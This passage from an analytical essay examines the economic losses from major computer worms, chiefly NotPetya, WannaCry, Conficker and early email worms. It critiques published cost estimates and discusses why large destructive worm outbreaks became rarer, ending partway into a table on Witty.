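Heritage Valley had two hospitals, 60 offices and 18 smaller facilities. Staff lost patient histories and laboratory records. For about a week they could not use the systems for cardiology, nuclear medicine, radiology and surgery, and the administrative systems were down for almost a month. The Department of Justice called this a threat to public health but gave no number of patients harmed. Crosignani and colleagues left hospitals and government agencies out of their study, so their total excludes losses like Heritage Valley's.

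### From eight companies to their customers

The eight companies lost $1.8 billion in total. Crosignani and colleagues also wanted to estimate the indirect loss to the companies' customers and suppliers.

The researchers began by searching company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit. They excluded firms in Ukraine and Russia and firms that were not publicly traded. They also left out a few other known victims, such as the law firm DLA Piper and the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain, because they lacked data on those firms' trading partners. For the remaining eight firms, they used a commercial database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers.

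The researchers then compared each of these firms with unaffected firms of similar size in the same country and industry. They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one of which ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen, a line that NotPetya didn't hit. If the two firms' profits moved together before the attack and diverged afterward, the gap is an estimate of what the attack cost the Maersk customer. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The data covered 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018, and the affected customers had followed trends similar to those of their peers before 2017.

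Compared with those peers, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets. A typical firm in the data earned about 5% of its assets a year, so the drop was about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. Suppliers had no clear loss, perhaps because they could still deliver their goods or sell them to someone else. The customers' own customers had no clear loss either, so the damage seems to have stopped one step down the chain.

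Customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the firm that was hit lost 2.9% of assets, while those with five or more had no detectable loss. This makes it more likely that the attack caused the drop, because customers with more suppliers could switch when one stopped delivering.

The affected customers got through by spending cash and drawing on credit lines already agreed with their banks. The banks judged them riskier and charged them more, but the firms did not cut jobs or investment. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) points out that NotPetya did not hit the lenders, and that the losses could have been worse if it had. Gofman (2020), discussing *Pirates without Borders* at a conference, noted that a firm hit by an attack may also give its customers less time to pay and ask its own suppliers for more time.

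### How solid the $7.3 billion is

Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. They call this figure conservative, and the abstract of their 2023 journal version still describes a four-fold amplification. The evidence that customers lost money is reasonably good, but the amount is much less certain.

One reason is statistical error. The study's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 2.5% of assets. If the dollar figure scales in proportion, it could be from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

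The conversion into dollars is a bigger problem. The researchers say they combined the drop with the number of customers in four size groups, their average assets and their average rate of profit. Their published averages give $7.3 billion only if each customer lost 1.3% of its *profit*. But they had measured a loss of 1.3% of *assets*, which for these customers is about 16 times as much and would come to about $118 billion a year.

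A loss of $118 billion isn't believable either. The measured drop in profits is an average that weights every firm equally, but the largest quarter of the customers held about four-fifths of the assets. A company with $100 billion in assets and hundreds of suppliers probably lost much less, in proportion, than a small manufacturer waiting for one container. The $7.3 billion may still be about right, but the measured drop doesn't establish it.

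### Losses counted twice and losses left out

Even an accurate sum of company losses would not equal the loss to society, because rival shipping lines may have carried some of the cargo that Maersk turned away. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, for example, said €35 million in sales had moved from the second quarter to the third. Lost revenue is also usually larger than lost profit, because a company that loses a sale may save part of the cost of making the product.

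Halstead and Righetti point out that the comparison between customers and their peers has a similar flaw. Suppose one equipment maker's profit falls by $10 million because its shipments are stuck, and a competitor's rises by $6 million because it picks up the orders. The comparison shows a gap of $16 million, although the two firms together have lost only $4 million. Repair costs don't have this problem, since nobody else gains when a company rebuilds its servers.

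Leaving out Ukraine, by contrast, makes the total too low. Halstead and Righetti tried to correct for this, allowing for lower incomes there, and got about $17 billion. They started from the study's combined total of $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, so their correction implies Ukrainian losses of more than $4 billion. That is several times the 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million, that Ukraine's finance minister claimed at the time. The minister's figure is weak too. In the news article that reported it, the head of the country's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

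If the minister was roughly right, Ukraine's loss was small in dollars but large relative to its economy. The $9.1 billion counted elsewhere was about 0.011% of world output, and Ukraine lost around 45 times that share of its own output.

The best-known total, at least $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, who gave it to Greenberg. Halstead and Righetti found no public calculation behind it. Crosignani and colleagues' total of $9.1 billion is close, but $7.3 billion of that is uncertain, so it adds little support for Bossert's figure. A total of about $10 billion is plausible, as is half or twice that amount.

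### Why the damage stopped where it did

NotPetya had capable authors with a clear aim, but the way it spread did much to limit the damage. WannaCry attacked addresses across the Internet, while NotPetya used EternalBlue only inside networks it had already entered. A company was at risk if it used M.E.Doc or had a network connection to someone who did. A company with no link to Ukraine was fairly safe even if it had never installed the patch.

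NotPetya could still do a lot of damage abroad, because many multinationals had connected their offices into one worldwide network. Of the estimated 670,000 infections, roughly 170,000 were outside Ukraine. WPP's experience suggests that internal barriers helped. The company had more than $40 billion in assets, but its systems were only partly connected and it lost $15 million. Halstead and Righetti think the worm's creators could easily have made it spread between networks too, and a version built to spread worldwide could have cost far more.

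Recovery also limited the losses. The worm made disks unreadable but left most of the hardware usable, so a company with copies of its data elsewhere could reinstall its machines. Crosignani and colleagues say many of the affected companies stopped operating normally for about three to four weeks. Some work could continue on paper meanwhile, as it did at Maersk. This is easier for a firm that moves containers than for a vaccine maker such as Merck, where computers help run production. Merck's reported loss was more than twice Maersk's.

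The attackers had no obvious way to interfere with the recovery. Once the worm had wiped a machine, it was no longer running there, and it could not respond when staff restored a server or found another way to take orders. An intruder still inside the network might have gone after the backups or attacked the rebuilt machines.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studied Russia's operations in Ukraine and reported the estimate of 500,000 infections there, thinks attacks like this one are inherently hard to control. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation usually loses on one of the other two.

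The trade-off arises because the attacker has to work through the victim's own systems. In an article for Lawfare, Maschmeyer explains that the attacker must also stay hidden until the damage is done, since a victim who notices can cancel passwords, patch the flaw and remove the malware. Learning an unfamiliar system without being noticed takes time, so an attacker in a hurry knows less about what the attack will do. An attacker who wants larger effects has to interfere with more systems, which makes discovery and accidents more likely.

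Stuxnet fits this pattern, with years of preparation, tight control over the payload and a modest effect. So do the attacks on Ukraine's power supply in 2015 and 2016, which took enormous effort and achieved very little, according to a Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book. NotPetya's attackers achieved intensity but lost control of the worm. They released it less than three months after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and it caused its $10 billion of damage "by mistake", according to the review.

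The damage abroad may not have been a mistake. The attackers had broken into M.E.Doc and could have guessed that foreign companies used it, and they may not have minded hurting firms that did business in Ukraine. But they didn't make the worm spread across the Internet, which would have been the simplest way to hit other countries. Most likely, they wanted to damage Ukraine, expected some damage elsewhere and misjudged how much.

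Maschmeyer concluded that the trade-off limits the strategic value of cyber operations. Healey (2022) objected that this conclusion does not account for several key factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use such operations in many situations, but argued that any operation relying on secret access has the same limits and so works less well when the goal is important and urgent.

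NotPetya is good evidence for the theory's claim about control, though it is only one case. It is weaker evidence that losing control made the attack less useful to Russia, because most of the unplanned damage fell on others. The trade-off mainly restrains attackers who want a particular result and would regret hitting the wrong target, because an attacker who only wants to do as much damage as possible loses nothing by giving up control.

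## How losses are estimated and how far the figures can be trusted

The rough $10 billion total for NotPetya is the best-supported loss figure for any worm. Most earlier totals come from companies that never published their calculations.

### What goes into an estimate

Suppose a worm disables 1,000 office computers for eight hours each. Each worker costs $30 an hour and gets half as much done without a computer, so the lost work is worth $120,000. A technician who costs $50 an hour needs two hours to clean each machine, which adds $100,000. The company also loses $40,000 in profit on $100,000 of missed sales. The total loss is $260,000, or $260 per machine.

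Counting the full wage and the full value of the missed sales gives $440,000 for the same outage. Published totals rarely include enough detail to tell which choice the estimator made.

The number of machines may be measured, as it was for Code Red, or guessed, as it was for Morris. Wages come from official statistics, hours lost usually from a survey or an assumption, and lost sales from company accounts, if the company reports them. Even repair, the easiest cost to measure, can be ambiguous. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of a company that brings forward an upgrade it had already planned. Someone has to decide whether the attack caused that spending.

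Errors in these numbers multiply. If the estimates of the number of machines, the hours and the cost per hour could each be anywhere from half to twice the true value, the estimated total could be anywhere from an eighth of the true loss to eight times it.

Victims often can't or won't supply better numbers. In a 2003 survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute, a membership body for security staff, 75% of organisations reported losses from computer crime, but only 47% could put a figure on them. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosing losses could lead to lawsuits, worry lenders or drive customers away. When the US Census Bureau tested a survey on computer security, fewer than half of the companies responded. Unreported losses make totals too low, so not every error inflates them.

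Some economists have used share prices instead. Four studies that Cashell and colleagues reviewed found that a company's shares typically fell by 1% to 5% in the days after an attack on it. This method compares the attacked company's shares with those of other companies, so it works much less well for a worm that hits thousands of companies at once. A fall over a few days also may not last.

### Two firms behind the early figures

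Cashell and colleagues found that the press took most of its cost figures from two consulting firms, Computer Economics in California and mi2g in Britain. The table compares the firms' estimates with those that Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, chose for his dataset of costly cyber events. All figures are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Outbreak | Computer Economics | mi2g | Johansmeyer's choice |
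|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa (1999) | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.3 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | 8.75 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Code Red (2001) | 2.75 | 2.62 | 2.25 |
| Klez (2002) | 0.75 | 14.89 | 18.9 |
| Slammer (2003) | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1 |
| SoBig (2003) | 1.10 | 30.91 | 37 |

Computer Economics outlined its method. It collected data from its clients, surveys and security companies, and scaled this data up to the whole world using unpublished standard amounts for clean-up, lost productivity and lost revenue. mi2g said it drew on contacts at banks and insurers, hacker bulletin boards and anonymous criminal sources, and then applied secret formulas. Outsiders could not check either firm's work. Cashell and colleagues called such estimates anecdotal rather than statistical, and noted that both firms sold security services.

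mi2g's totals for digital attacks also included falls in share prices. Shares fall partly because investors expect the company to lose business, so adding the fall to the lost business can count the same loss twice.

The two firms' estimates for Code Red and Slammer nearly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the firms may have used the same press reports or each other's figures. Both put the damage from ILOVEYOU at exactly $8.75 billion, and they are very unlikely to have reached that figure independently.

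The totals also look doubtful when divided by the number of infections. Code Red's 359,000 infections would have cost more than $7,000 each, which is hard to believe because restarting a machine removed the worm and many were office or home desktops. The firms may have included damage from Code Red II, or the cost of checking and patching servers that were never infected. Slammer's total comes to at least $14,000 per infection. That is somewhat easier to believe, because one infected server could cut off a whole site, but most of those sites were back online within hours.

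The only loss estimate for the Morris worm is the Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million. Given his count of 1,000 to 3,000 machines, the cost per machine could have been anywhere from about $33 to $10,000. Johansmeyer's dataset starts in 1998, so it doesn't cover Morris.

### SoBig and Melissa

SoBig, a 2003 email worm that turned infected machines into senders of spam, has the widest spread of estimates. According to Halstead and Righetti, speakers and sources at a single US House committee hearing in November 2003 put its cost at anything from $500 million to $30 billion. mi2g's figure for SoBig was 28 times that of Computer Economics, and more than twice what Computer Economics expected all viruses and worms to cost in 2003.

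Part of the gap may come from what each firm counted. SoBig came in several versions, and Cashell and colleagues suggest that one firm may have combined episodes the other kept separate. The number of infections is also unclear. Halstead and Righetti cite one source for more than a million infected systems and another for tens of millions. mi2g's total works out to about $31,000 per machine if a million were infected, which is implausible for a worm that mostly sent email, and about $1,500 if 20 million were.

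Melissa spread by email in 1999 and clogged mail systems. A 2012 article put its cost at more than $1 billion, without giving a source or calculation. The man who released it agreed in a plea deal that it had caused more than $80 million in damage. That figure is an agreed minimum rather than a measurement, but prosecutors had no obvious reason to accept one far below what they could prove. Melissa infected about 100,000 machines, so $80 million comes to $800 per machine and $1 billion to $10,000. Because the worm destroyed nothing, a figure closer to $800 seems more likely.

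How fast losses grew also depends heavily on whose figures one uses. Between 1997 and 2003, annual losses doubled in the survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute, roughly quadrupled according to Computer Economics, and rose a hundredfold according to mi2g. For 1999 to 2003, Halstead and Righetti found a 46-fold rise in mi2g's data and a 1.6-fold rise in the survey. If the survey's growth rate were right, major attacks in 2003 would have cost about $4 billion instead of $120 billion.

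That correction is rough. The survey covered all computer crime, and its respondents were volunteers, so worm losses could have grown much faster than the total. The correction also starts from Johansmeyer's 1999 figure, which covers only Melissa. If the Melissa figure is ten times too high, $4 billion is too high as well.

### How Johansmeyer chose his figures

The dataset now covers 24 events since 1998. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates for them in 20 sources, many of them online lists of the worst viruses in history. For ten events he had only one figure, or several copies of the same one. In *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, an earlier article on 21 of the events, he admitted that information about the methods was "virtually non-existent". He thought the repetition of many estimates gave them some respectability, but a guess doesn't become more reliable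 when other websites copy it.

Halstead and Righetti cite his 2023 work and write that he takes the higher figure where sources disagree. In the 2026 version he used his own judgement. He still took the higher of two figures for Nimda, a 2001 worm, because he had no other way to choose between them, but he averaged the figures for Code Red. He rejected the highest figures for a data theft in 2023 and the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024 after comparing them with what insurers expected to pay.

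For the biggest early worms, he relied on mi2g to choose between conflicting estimates. The SoBig estimates he found fell into two groups, at about $30 billion and about $37 billion, and he chose the higher group because it included mi2g's figure. He did the same for Klez, another email worm. His defence of mi2g is weak. He says the best sign of its credibility may be that other experts criticised it, but those experts accused it of exaggerating.

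His ranges also leave out low estimates that were available. His range for SoBig starts at $30 billion, although he lists the 2003 hearing among his sources and Computer Economics had published a figure of $1.1 billion. He found the $80 million estimate for Melissa on the FBI's website but excluded it as an outlier.

The estimates for NotPetya show that a narrow range can be unreliable. Johansmeyer had five estimates and dropped two, both from a study by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, because they were so far apart, at $3 billion and $57 billion. That left a range of $8 billion to $10 billion, and the $8 billion came from an off-the-cuff remark he had made himself at an insurance workshop.

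Johansmeyer is open about most of these problems and asks other researchers to improve on his choices. His main argument, that cyberattacks cost less than natural disasters, doesn't depend on accurate figures, because overestimating cyber losses only makes it harder to prove. Even on his figures, cyberattacks cost a little over $130 billion in 2003, the worst year, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024. But overestimates matter a great deal to anyone who uses the dataset to rank worms or judge whether they are getting worse.

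### Conficker's $9.1 billion

All four of Johansmeyer's sources for Conficker put its cost at about $9.1 billion. The figure comes from an April 2009 analysis by the Cyber Secure Institute, quoted in *Conficker's estimated economic cost?* (Webster, 2009). The institute extrapolated from the average cost of similar past attacks and included the cost of fighting the worm and buying protective software. It concluded that the total could be "as high as" $9.1 billion, but later lists dropped those words and presented the maximum as an estimate.

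The same analysis estimated the loss at about $200 million if Conficker had infected fewer than 200,000 machines, which is at least $1,000 per machine. At $1,000 each, a loss of $9.1 billion would require about nine million infections. The Conficker Working Group's most recent count at the time was 3.5 million, which would put the total at $3.5 billion.

Even $1,000 looks high, because millions of owners left the worm in place for years and spent nothing on removing it. Many probably never noticed it. If the studies of past attacks relied on figures like those of Computer Economics and mi2g, the estimate also contains their errors.

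Something similar happened to the figure for NotPetya's damage in Ukraine. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* quotes the original Ukrainian report, in which the finance minister expected losses of up to 0.5% of GDP. Halstead and Righetti treat this upper limit as his estimate.

### Where WannaCry's $1 billion to $4 billion comes from

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's worldwide cost, so they made two of their own. For the upper figure they assumed that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya. WannaCry probably did less harm per machine, since victims could sometimes recover their files, so this should give a maximum:

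- NotPetya's cost of $10 billion, divided by 664,000 infections, gives the cost per infection.
- That cost, multiplied by WannaCry's 230,000 infections, gives about $4 billion.

They give the cost per infection as $17,000, but $10 billion divided by 664,000 is about $15,000. They may have divided $11.3 billion, their figure for NotPetya's cost in 2023 dollars, which would give $17,000. The slip matters little, because it raises WannaCry's total only from $3.5 billion to $3.9 billion.

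The infection count, which goes back to one anonymous expert, matters much more. If NotPetya infected half as many machines as that count, each infection cost twice as much, and the maximum for WannaCry rises to about $7 billion. If NotPetya infected twice as many, the maximum falls to $1.7 billion.

NotPetya's total is just as uncertain. Halstead and Righetti based one estimate on the Ukrainian minister's claim, dividing $560 million by 500,000 infections to get $1,100 per infection, then raising that amount for richer countries in proportion to income. This gave $2.6 billion worldwide, which they trust less than their other estimate of $17 billion. WannaCry's total would be $0.9 billion based on the lower figure and $5.9 billion based on the higher one.

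The lower estimate of $1 billion starts from the £5.9 million of lost hospital care in England, which Halstead and Righetti scaled up to the whole NHS and then to the world, using assumptions they call highly subjective. The result depends heavily on the scaling method. In a footnote, they test the assumption that the world economy lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget. The £5.9 million then becomes $4.4 billion worldwide, and the Department of Health's £92 million becomes $68 billion, almost seven times the usual total for NotPetya. The $68 billion is implausibly high because the NHS was among the worst-hit organisations, so most of the world must have lost a much smaller share.

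Johansmeyer uses an estimate of $4 billion for WannaCry's losses, which comes from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. CBS News reported on 16 May 2017, four days after the outbreak began, that losses could reach that amount, so the figure was closer to a forecast than a measurement. Other reports attribute an estimate of $8 billion to Cyence. Halstead and Righetti could not find the original source or a calculation for either figure.

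The lower end of the range seems more likely. In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's modelled an imaginary ransomware worm and estimated losses that work out to about $2,800 per infected machine, including lost business and losses passed on to other firms. At that rate WannaCry would have cost about $640 million. Lloyd's doesn't fully explain its calculation either, but its figure suggests that $15,000 per machine is too high for an attack in which many victims lost only some of their files.

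### If the early figures are too high

Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. That would change which attack was the costliest. Johansmeyer lists SoBig and MyDoom (a 2004 email worm) at about $73 billion each in 2025 dollars, and NotPetya at $13 billion. If all his figures for attacks before 2009 are at least six times too high, NotPetya was the costliest on his list.

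Lower estimates for the early attacks would change what counts as a large attack. The average event on Johansmeyer's list cost $14.8 billion, which makes NotPetya look unremarkable. If the events before 2009 cost a tenth of what he lists, the average falls to about $2.4 billion, and NotPetya cost more than five times as much. The Loop describes a test by three insurance scholars in which an attack is economically significant if it costs between 0.2% and 2% of GDP. Only MyDoom and SoBig have passed it, at just over 0.3% of US GDP, and neither would pass at a tenth of its published cost.

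Lower figures would therefore make it even clearer that worms have cost less than natural disasters, as Johansmeyer claims. They would also fit the suggestion in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) that the US government may be hasty in considering financial support for catastrophic cyber losses. But they would weaken his argument that the worst attacks are probably in the past, which relies on the size of the early losses. More than 80% of the losses in his dataset, by value, come from 1998 to 2004.

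### The outbreaks compared

For Code Red and Slammer, the top of each range below is the higher of the two consulting firms' figures. The bottom is about a tenth of the lower figure, to allow for the inflation that Halstead and Righetti suspect. Conficker's range runs between the two figures from the 2009 analysis. Nobody measured downtime across all victims, so the downtime column describes typical or well-documented cases.

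| Outbreak | Infections | Typical downtime | Best loss range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | 1,000 to 6,000 | two to five days | $100,000 to $10 million | low |
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | probably hours | $0.3 billion to $2.75 billion | low |
| Slammer (2003) | more than 75,000 | hours | $0.1 billion to $1.25 billion | low |
| Conficker (2008) | about 10 million | little, though infections lasted years | $0.2 billion to $9.1 billion | very low |
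| Stuxnet (2010) | about 100,000 | almost none outside Natanz | no estimate in money; about 1,000 centrifuges | fair for the centrifuges |
| WannaCry (2017) | about 230,000 | days to a week | $1 billion to $4 billion | low |
| NotPetya (2017) | about 670,000, from one expert | ten days to four weeks at large firms | $5 billion to $20 billion | moderate |

NotPetya probably cost more than Morris, Code Red, Slammer or WannaCry, since the bottom of its range is above the top of theirs. But the gap between NotPetya and WannaCry is partly a result of how WannaCry's maximum was estimated. That estimate uses NotPetya's cost per infection, so it is always about a third of NotPetya's total cost. If NotPetya cost $20 billion, WannaCry could have cost as much as $7 billion.

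## What kept the damage down: defence, attackers' choices, mistakes and luck

Thirteen of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti studied appeared between 1999 and 2004. Only four followed in the next 19 years: Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. Part of this drop may be due to inflated early damage estimates, which could have put worms on Johansmeyer's list that did much less damage than its $800 million threshold. If those estimates are ten times too high, Melissa, Code Red and Slammer fall below the threshold.

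The infection counts still point to a real decline. At least six of the worms released before 2005 infected more than a million machines each, and of those released later, only Storm Worm and Conficker did. Halstead and Righetti mainly credit better defences.

### Filters, patches and firewalls

Ten of the 13 early worms spread at least partly by email. Microsoft introduced an email filter in 2003 that was stopping more than 90% of spam a year later, and Google now claims to stop more than 99.9%. These are the companies' own figures for spam, and a worm's message may be harder to catch because it comes from someone the recipient knows.

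A filter can stop a worm without catching every copy. Suppose each infected computer emails 100 people and five of them open the attachment, so every infection leads to five more. If a filter removes 90% of the messages, each infection leads to an average of only 0.5 more, and the outbreak dies out. Without filters, one person could probably still start a large outbreak with little work. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks to write.

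Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, in response to the worms. The next year it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5% to 90%, according to sources that Halstead and Righetti cite. This mattered because most worms used old flaws. Code Red, Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all exploited flaws for which Microsoft had already released patches.

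Patching also slows a worm down, because each copy takes longer to find a machine it can infect. If owners had patched nine-tenths of the machines that Code Red infected, the logistic model implies that the worm would have needed about 58 hours to reach half of the remaining machines, instead of about seven hours to reach half of the original number, so people would have had much more time to respond. With the same share patched, Slammer would still have needed only about 18 minutes, although it would have had just 7,500 machines left to infect.

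The 90% figure can't have held for every patch, since many computers still lacked the Conficker patch months after its release. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. More recently, though, Microsoft has reported that 80% to 90% of Windows users install patches within a month.

A firewall can protect even an unpatched computer by refusing connections that nobody inside the network asked for. In August 2004 Microsoft turned on Windows XP's built-in firewall by default. Firewalls help much less once a worm is inside the network. Conficker could enter an office on a USB stick, and NotPetya came in through a trusted program and then spread using administrators' passwords.

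Newer versions of Windows are also harder to take over. EternalBlue alone gave an attacker complete control of a machine. Halstead and Righetti, citing Google, think that would now probably take a chain of three or four exploits. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. Many organisations also run security software that might catch a previously unseen worm by looking for unusual behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting thousands of others.

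If major worms had kept appearing at the rate of 1999 to 2004, there would have been about 41 between 2005 and 2023 instead of four. Defence probably explains much of that difference but not all of it, because attackers' aims changed too.

### Why strong exploits are scarce

Better defences made worm authors more dependent on elite exploits such as EternalBlue. These exploits need no action by the user, give the attacker at least an administrator's control and work on more than ten million systems. Halstead and Righetti think five of the 17 worms used one: Nimda, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya.

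Developing an exploit like EternalBlue costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million, according to one study. The estimate is based on a press report that NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. Nobody outside the agency knows how many analysts there were, so the study calculates the cost for one, three and five. At $130,000 a year each, plus 40% for overheads, the totals are $182,000, $546,000 and $910,000 in 2012 dollars. These figures leave out failed attempts to find a suitable flaw, and elsewhere the study extends the range to $10 million. A ransomware or wiper payload like those in WannaCry and NotPetya sells for about $1,000.

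Market prices also suggest that these exploits are hard to make. Brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one. If tens of thousands of individual hackers could write them, sellers would undercut each other and the price would collapse. One broker's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, perhaps because the work is getting harder, though buyers may also have more to gain.

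In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published several of these exploits, and within eleven weeks three notable worms, WannaCry, EternalRocks and NotPetya, had used them. EternalRocks used seven of the leaked NSA tools, while WannaCry used two. EternalRocks had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down within a few weeks, after press coverage. That these worms followed the leak so quickly is good evidence that a lack of exploits had been holding some attackers back.

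But it can't have been the only obstacle. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no individual or criminal group used it to build a worm as damaging as WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti infer that the rest of the work is still difficult, at least within the roughly three months before most people had installed the patch. Even WannaCry's code, which a state's hackers wrote, was full of mistakes.

### Who released worms, and why

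The table groups the 17 worms by who probably released them, following Halstead and Righetti. They are unsure about five of the eight worms in the first row: Klez, SirCam, SoBig, Slammer and MyDoom.

| Likely source | Worms | Worms that damaged data |
|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers | Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Klez, SirCam, SoBig, Slammer, MyDoom, Sasser | ILOVEYOU, SirCam |
| Organised groups | Yaha, Storm Worm, Conficker | none |
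| States | WannaCry, NotPetya | WannaCry, NotPetya |
| Unknown | Code Red, Nimda, Swen, Mimail | none |

None of the 17 worms was clearly written to cause destruction for its own sake. Four were clearly meant to make money: Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker and WannaCry. Two had particular targets: NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine, and Yaha came from Indian hackers retaliating against Pakistani ones. Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Sasser may have been meant to cause widespread destruction, although ILOVEYOU and Sasser may have been written to show off their creators' skill.

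The motive for the other worms is doubtful or unknown. Halstead and Righetti argue that the five with no known motive were probably written to cause destruction or to show off, because they had no obvious way to make money. Destruction seems an unlikely motive for Slammer, one of the five, because its author could have made it erase hard drives with a little more code but didn't.

People have several reasons not to release a destructive worm. Police have often caught worm authors, and a worm that hits many countries gives more governments a reason to look for its author. Criminals also risk losing their own government's protection. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic dispute. Collecting ransoms from thousands of small victims takes more negotiation than collecting from a few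 rich ones.

States have to worry about retaliation and about hitting themselves or their allies. NotPetya infected many Russian companies. North Korea has few computers on the Internet, but a worm it released could easily spread to China, its main trading partner.

States can also usually get more from an exploit by using it quietly, as the NSA did when it spied with EternalBlue for at least five years. Governments generally tolerate spying more than destruction. Targeted theft also makes more money than worms do. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, while WannaCry raised very little.

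Changing motives may therefore explain part of the decline after 2005. Many early worm writers seem to have been individuals with little to gain, while three of the four later worms were meant to make money. As online crime became more profitable, skilled hackers had more reason to avoid attention. Defences improved in the same years, so the timing doesn't show how much each change contributed. The burst of worms after the 2017 leak suggests that defences mattered more, because a sudden supply of strong exploits was enough to bring major worms back.

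These incentives probably prevented a lot of damage. Conficker's authors, for example, could have sent out a wiper before defenders blocked their domains, but they didn't.

### BlueKeep and other flaws that led to no outbreak

In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature. An attacker could exploit it without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft was worried enough to release a patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Later that month the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the Internet and found nearly a million vulnerable machines, more than either Code Red or WannaCry had infected.

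No major worm used BlueKeep. A public exploit appeared only in September, which gave owners almost four months to install the patch. In the autumn, attackers used BlueKeep to install software that generates cryptocurrency, but their malware didn't copy itself. The exploit also often crashed the target, which would have made it a poor basis for a worm, because a crashed machine can't infect others. Anyone able to write a more reliable exploit may have had better uses for it than a worm.

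Strong exploits have continued to appear without leading to worms. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search Google's database of zero-days that attackers had used, and found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. They call this analysis preliminary, and the true number is probably higher because some exploits stay secret for years. The known developers had little reason to release a worm. They were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and an independent researcher called Orange Tsai.

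Patching has also become faster for some dangerous flaws. In 2021 attackers broke into organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers. Ten days after the patch came out, 80% of servers had it, and after 23 days more than 92% did. Halstead and Righetti think patching was unusually fast because the attacks were already under way.

### Witty, which destroyed the machines it used

HITB's *witty extinction* says the Witty worm helped to disprove a belief, widespread in 2004, that a destructive worm would stop itself by killing the machines it needs to spread.

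Witty began to spread on 19 March 2004. Shannon and Moore (2004) report in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it attacked a buffer overflow in firewall programs from the company Internet Security Systems. The company had already released fixed versions, but the worm appeared only a day after the flaw became public, according to the blog post *The Witty Worm was special*. All of its victims were infected through security software they had installed.

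Only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable to Witty. CAIDA found that it took 30 minutes longer to infect them than Slammer took to infect its own targets, but this was still too fast for anyone to stop it. Users of less common software had often assumed that worms would not affect them, and Witty showed that a worm could spread even when few computers were vulnerable.

In the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004), Colleen Shannon calls Witty the first widespread Internet worm with a destructive payload. That is true only if email worms don't count, because ILOVEYOU had corrupted documents four years earlier. The table of 17 worms omits Witty, presumably because no one claimed it had cost more than $800 million, so the count of four data-damaging worms is at least one too low.

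Witty could spread because it destroyed machines slowly. According to Shannon and Moore, the worm sent 20,000 packets from each infected computer to random addresses, overwrote a random part of the disk, and started again. A computer could survive many rounds of this before losing something essential.

A rough calculation shows why the delay mattered. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so the expected number of new infections from one round, early in the outbreak, is:

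20,000 × 12,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.056

On average a copy needed about 18 rounds to infect one new machine. If the first round had destroyed the computer, 100 infections would have led to only about six more, and the worm would have died out almost at once. So a destructive worm does stop itself if it destroys its hosts quickly and has few machines to infect.

A worm that destroys its hosts can still spread if the vulnerable population is large enough. With more than about 215,000 vulnerable machines, a single round of 20,000 packets would find more than one victim on average, so the worm could spread even if it destroyed every computer after one round. Code Red and Conficker both had more vulnerable machines than that. A worm's author can also program it to wait before doing any harm, although Halstead and Righetti note that this makes the worm harder to write.

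The destruction helped end the outbreak. CAIDA found that the number of infected machines fell quickly as disks failed, networks filtered the traffic and owners installed the patch. But by then Witty had infected nearly every machine it could. An analysis quoted in eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* predicted that the worm would eventually disappear, along with all the systems it had infected.

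### Mistakes that reduced the damage and mistakes that added to it

Worm authors and the people fighting them also made mistakes. A flaw in Witty's random-number generator seems to have spared about 10% of the Internet, according to *Witty Worm Kick-Start Methods Revealed*, voixderaison's short Slashdot summary of a news report. The table lists the accidents that probably mattered most.

| Outbreak | Reduced the damage | Increased the damage |
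|---|---|---|
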